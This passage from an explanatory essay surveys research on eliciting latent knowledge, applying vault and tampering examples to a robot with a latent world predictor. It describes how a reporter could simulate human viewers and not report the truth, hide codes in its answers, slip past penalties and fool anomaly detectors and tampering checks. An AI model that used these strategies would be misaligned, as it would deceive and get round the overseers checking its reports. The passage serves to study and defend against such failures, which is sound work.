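A better-informed person could write the labels. In the vault example, a human operator could plan and carry out a theft that would fool other viewers, then label the video truthfully. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer happens to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets this case wrong. In the robot example, a technician could unlatch the table's folding leaf out of the camera's view and label the recording.

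The counterexample is a reporter that simulates an ideal viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. Its answers match the operator's labels, but it misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

AI assistants might help the labelers understand more. But training a network to predict may take far fewer resources than doing science and explaining the results to people, so the assistants could lag behind the predictor. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computing power than the ordinary system. They also consider searching directly for the model of the world that would help people predict best. That model might contain nothing corresponding to "diamond", so people couldn't use it for labeling. They call this problem ontology mismatch. In a JEPA the mismatch seems only partial, since probes can find the positions of familiar objects, but nobody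 knows how much of the latent space has no human counterpart.

Another approach is to train the reporter on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it will generalize to the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest held in early 2022, objects that the reporter may instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly more careful than any in the training data, and that evaluator can still be fooled. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. During training, it tells the model how good the oversight is, and in deployment it asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. *ELK prize results* anticipates this version too and points out that training doesn't determine how the model will respond to that request, because no ideal evaluator produced any of the training labels.

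Robot researchers can also train the reporter in a simulator that records the truth. The center worries that a reporter could translate directly in simulation but still simulate people on real data. It also doubts that anyone can build simulations realistic enough for a powerful general predictor, though this second doubt applies less to a simulation of a table, a cup and one robot arm.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on training with labels alone. They describe training as a causal diagram in which an evaluator rewards answers that match its best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the reporter can learn to predict, every reporter that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the honest reporter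 and the simulator both earn the highest possible reward. A training method that does not favor one over the other may then produce either.

The second result shows that a simulator is possible, but not that one is likely. The proof also assumes that the model and its overseers divide the world into the same variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch. A method that examines how the reporter works, and not only its answers, could still distinguish a simulator from an honest reporter.

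### Penalties on how the reporter works

Christiano and colleagues explore that opening by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = label error + λ · penalty

When neither reporter has any label error, the penalty determines which one training selects, so the researchers need a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity favors the human simulator over the direct translator when the predictor is large enough. The direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts, which can be simpler than the human simulator's whole model of human beliefs. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the model of human beliefs stays the same size. If the predictor tracks atoms, even counting the people in a room requires a long, complicated function.

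Penalizing computation time has the same weakness but is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so a direct translator can reuse that work, while a human simulator has to start its reasoning from the video. Christiano and colleagues think carefully chosen training questions might make simulation slow enough that training favors the direct translator, but they leave open how to find such questions.

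Overseers could also penalize the reporter for using information that the predictor computes late, since the vault's predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video. This fails if a robber takes control of the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. The predictor may then establish that viewers will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the theft will happen, so the human simulator can answer earlier and incur a smaller penalty. The penalty would also be hard to apply to V-JEPA 2-AC, because its computation ends in a latent forecast and no stage is known to represent the camera's picture.

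The researchers also considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only a video, so it works with any video predictor, while a reporter that translates one predictor's internal states gives nonsense with another. But a human simulator could evade the penalty by including a test that recognizes its own predictor and giving nonsense for all others. With latent forecasts, it wouldn't need the test, because D already fits only one latent space.

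### Penalizing suspicious correlations

A human simulator treats every video separately, so its answers may form odd patterns across many videos. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault has, on average, a 1 percent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera. Some actions include a step, X, that repeatedly reads one location in memory. People think X makes no difference, but the predictor has learned that it raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent.

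After X, the video therefore shows a safe diamond about half the time. A viewer who sees this has two equally likely explanations, tampering or a successful defense, and rarely needs both. These are the answers that the two reporters would give over many cases with X:

| Answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera was tampered with | 49% | About 25% |
| The vault stopped the robber | 1% | About 25% |
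| Both | About 0.5% | Less than 0.5% |
| Both, if the events were independent | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The direct translator's answers are consistent with two independent events. The human simulator's answers make the events look almost mutually exclusive, although nothing in the vault makes them so. Penalizing such correlations would favor the direct translator, even though nobody knows the truth in any single case.

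The counterexample is a human simulator that finds the correlations a checker would notice and adjusts its answers to remove them. To do this, it must know where human expectations are wrong, which could require running the predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a smaller intermediate model might supply this knowledge with little computation. They also say their argument is far from conclusive and think some consistency check may still give the direct translator a large advantage.

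For the robot, overseers could check whether answers about the gripper hiding the cup are correlated with answers about the cup falling. They would need a reporter that answers both questions, a large set of forecasts, and some knowledge of how the two events are related. If the arm often knocks the cup over with the same movement that hides it, an honest reporter's answers should be correlated.

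### What the prize contest added

The contest received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Prizes went to proposals that survived the counterexamples published so far, but the center found new counterexamples to these as well. Most submissions explored approaches the center had already considered.

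Several entrants wanted to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state. Two situations can produce identical videos even though the diamond is present in only one. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, while a direct translator distinguishes them. The same approach is possible with latent forecasts when a full box and an empty box have different latent states but decode to the same picture.

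A reporter can earn this reward with arbitrary answers. For example, it might report that the box is full whenever one number in the latent state is above zero. The center describes this as using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit the video. Someone could detect this by opening 20 boxes and finding that about half the answers are wrong, but only where people have a way to check the answers.

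The largest group of prizes went to proposals that reward useful answers rather than merely varied ones. In the most common version, a second model uses the answers to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets more reward when the guesses improve. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its wording. Restricting it to yes or no prevents this, but it could still encode information in its answers to questions the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Overseers can easily ban irrelevant questions like that one. But the video also doesn't settle whether someone tampered with the camera, and overseers can't ban that question because it is the one they most want answered.

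Compression takes the opposite approach by removing what a human simulator needs. A compressor shortens the predictor's state so that it still supports answers to many questions, but another network can no longer reconstruct the video from it. This should make it hard for a reporter that reads the shortened state to predict what a viewer would believe. In the counterexample, the compressor itself predicts what a viewer would believe and efficiently encodes only those beliefs. The resulting code is shorter than any that preserves the predictor's real information. The center isn't sure that such a compressor is computationally feasible, so this counterexample requires a more pessimistic assumption than most.

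A JEPA encoder's own compression doesn't serve this purpose, since it may keep most of the camera's picture. Overseers would have to train a second compressor on the latent forecasts so that a decoder cannot reconstruct the picture from the compressed forecasts.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to require that the reporter's answers change smoothly. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the movement fits between two video frames. The real events barely change from one attempt to the next, but a human simulator reports theft in the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth, when the screen becomes undetectable. A penalty on sudden changes would catch this jump.

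The penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and distance in the predictor's latent space may be a poor one. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect. Latent states learned from video may be smoother, but physical outcomes can still change abruptly. Moving a cup two millimeters can make it fall, and a penalty on sudden changes would then count against the correct answer.

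### Forecasts made for unusual reasons

A human simulator and a direct translator can both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The direct translator is consistent because it exposes relations inside the predictor, while the human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits the video. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought examining such reasons was probably their most exciting approach, although they couldn't say precisely what a reason was.

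The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, develops the idea with the goal of telling whether the predictor expects a diamond on camera because the diamond will be there or because of tampering. Overseers collect forecasts from situations they trust, characterize the internal computation behind them, and flag any new forecast that reaches the same conclusion through a different computation. The reporter doesn't need to explain the tampering or even name it.

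The same approach could work for a robot that no human or machine is trying to deceive. Suppose the robot's camera feed freezes while a cup is standing on the table. If the predictor has learned to recognize a frozen feed, it will forecast the encoding of a standing cup because the next frame will repeat the last one, not because the cup will stay up. A detector fitted to ordinary forecasts might pick up the difference.

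The detector can also flag something new but harmless, such as the arm handling a new kind of cup, and it can miss a danger that the predictor doesn't represent, such as the unlatched leaf.

### Models trained to give false answers

To test whether a model still contains the correct information when its output is false, researchers need models that are wrong in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 of them by training eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, a sum counts as true for Bob only if its first digit is one too high, so "32 + 14 = 56" is true.

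Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates the situation of overseers who can check only easy, truthful cases but need answers in hard, untruthful ones.

Each probe's score was its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

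| Probe, tested on hard questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's answers, with Bob in the prompt | 0.53 |
| Best method, trained on Alice's easy questions and tested with Bob in the prompt | 0.79 |
| Trained and tested with Alice in the prompt | 0.87 |

The best method, which used correct labels for pairs of opposite answers, recovered about three-quarters of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 89 percent in the test without a jump in difficulty. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent when it learned from Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when it learned from all the questions, so adding unlabeled hard cases made it worse.

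Probes worked best in the middle of the network, and near the output their readings sometimes matched Bob's false answer. Joseph and colleagues also found V-JEPA 2's physical information easiest to read in the middle layers, so overseers of a latent predictor should probe earlier layers as well as its final output.

These results are encouraging, but the models were easy cases. Each had to answer the same questions correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, so training favored keeping the right answer easy to find. A robot's predictor lacks that training pressure because it never has to answer a question about a latch.

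Newer methods still use language models. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its benchmarks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate persona within a model to report on the model's internal states, whereas Activation Oracles use an external network.

### Anomaly detectors on the same models

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of false answers. They applied a probe at every layer, joined the outputs into one list x, and measured how far it lay from the lists for Alice's easy questions:

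distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average list for the trusted questions, and Σ describes how the entries normally vary together. A large distance indicates an unusual computation. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

Later tests were less favorable. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that detection was much worse in Llama 3.1 8B than in Mistral 7B on tasks other than arithmetic, although both were trained in the same way. Llama still produced the false answers, but its internal states for Alice and Bob were closer together. A false answer therefore doesn't guarantee an unusual internal state of the kind these detectors measure.

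Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some worked very well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

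The only vision models in this group of experiments were image classifiers. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that standard methods detected adversarial images fairly easily. But the researchers didn't test images designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, which is the harder case for a planner that searches for approved actions. The update also found that methods based on tracing the model's computation didn't consistently beat simpler ones that looked only at activations. This is disappointing because the approach was originally meant to examine reasons.

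### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a test for language models. Each example is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber alter a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then report the list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond and a hard rock remains. Other lines change the functions that report shine and print the contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

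A model learns to predict the measurements from 5,000 trusted programs, in which they are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 2,000 of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. The task is to distinguish these from the 8,000 in which the measurements are positive and the diamond is present, without seeing the true labels. Roger and colleagues built three more datasets with the same structure:

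| Dataset | Fact to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Did a fictional AI meet its profit target? | Bank website, call to the bank, transactions | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Did a condition apply to a text? | Three features of the rewritten text | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe with true labels |
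| Code | Is a function correct? | Test cases | No method closed much of the gap |

It is unclear how good the diamond results are. According to the main text, no method came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but the summary table lists four that did.

The best method on the stories used disagreement among the measurements. If the bank's website shows a profit and the transactions don't, somebody may have tried to tamper and failed. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize such disagreements, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. This works only if the model represents successful tampering much as it represents failed tampering. The text and code datasets lack strong evidence of failed attempts, and the researchers consider this a serious departure from realism.

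None of these tests used a robot or a latent world model, but a simulated version would be easy to design. A robot arm has to leave a cup on a table, monitored by an overhead camera, a pressure mat and a contact sensor in the gripper. In trusted runs, all three sensors work. In some untrusted runs, the cup falls while the camera feed is frozen, a block of the same weight lands on the mat, and the gripper registers a normal release. Researchers would train a latent predictor on the sensor data and a reporter on the trusted runs, then test whether the reporter detects the missing cup. As in the bottle experiment, they should also train a probe on the true outcomes.

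### Is a worst-case standard too strict?

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. Every proposal they set out in detail fails by this standard. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that some method meets it. Friedl and colleagues, writing in June 2026, also offer no solution.

Engineers rarely demand this much from one component. Mallen and colleagues argue that an elicitation method can help even if it is no more accurate than the other checks, as long as it makes different mistakes. The benefit shrinks when the errors are correlated, as it does with pairs of models. Some of the counterexamples also require extreme predictors. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example with ever more layers of physics isn't realistic, and a tabletop robot is very different from that example.

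They answer that a method that works on today's models may fail soon after models surpass people, with little warning and little time to replace it. The failure would be hard to notice because it would occur in exactly the cases that nobody can check. They also find the strict standard practical for research, since they can examine many proposals on paper in the time it would take to test one. The figures for the camera check and the reporter illustrate their concern. People can measure the 25 percent only on falls they know about, and a planner that searches for approved actions will look for the falls that both checks miss.

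Christiano and colleagues' advice for an emergency is less strict. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that contradicts what a viewer would believe probably isn't simulating the viewer, so one direct translator in the group could be enough. This reasoning fails if training rewards alarms or disagreement for their own sake. With latent forecasts, an alarm could also come from a bad translation, so the group would probably raise more false alarms than in the vault example. They thought a mixture of such methods could plausibly work for straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to run their own optimization processes.

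An ordinary engineering standard seems reasonable for the folding leaf because a technician can inspect the latch. If the reporter correctly identifies all 60 randomly chosen unlatched leaves, we can be 95 percent confident that its true miss rate is below 5 percent. That figure applies to leaves like those in the sample, so once the planner starts choosing actions because the reporter approves them, the technician has to draw a new sample from those actions.
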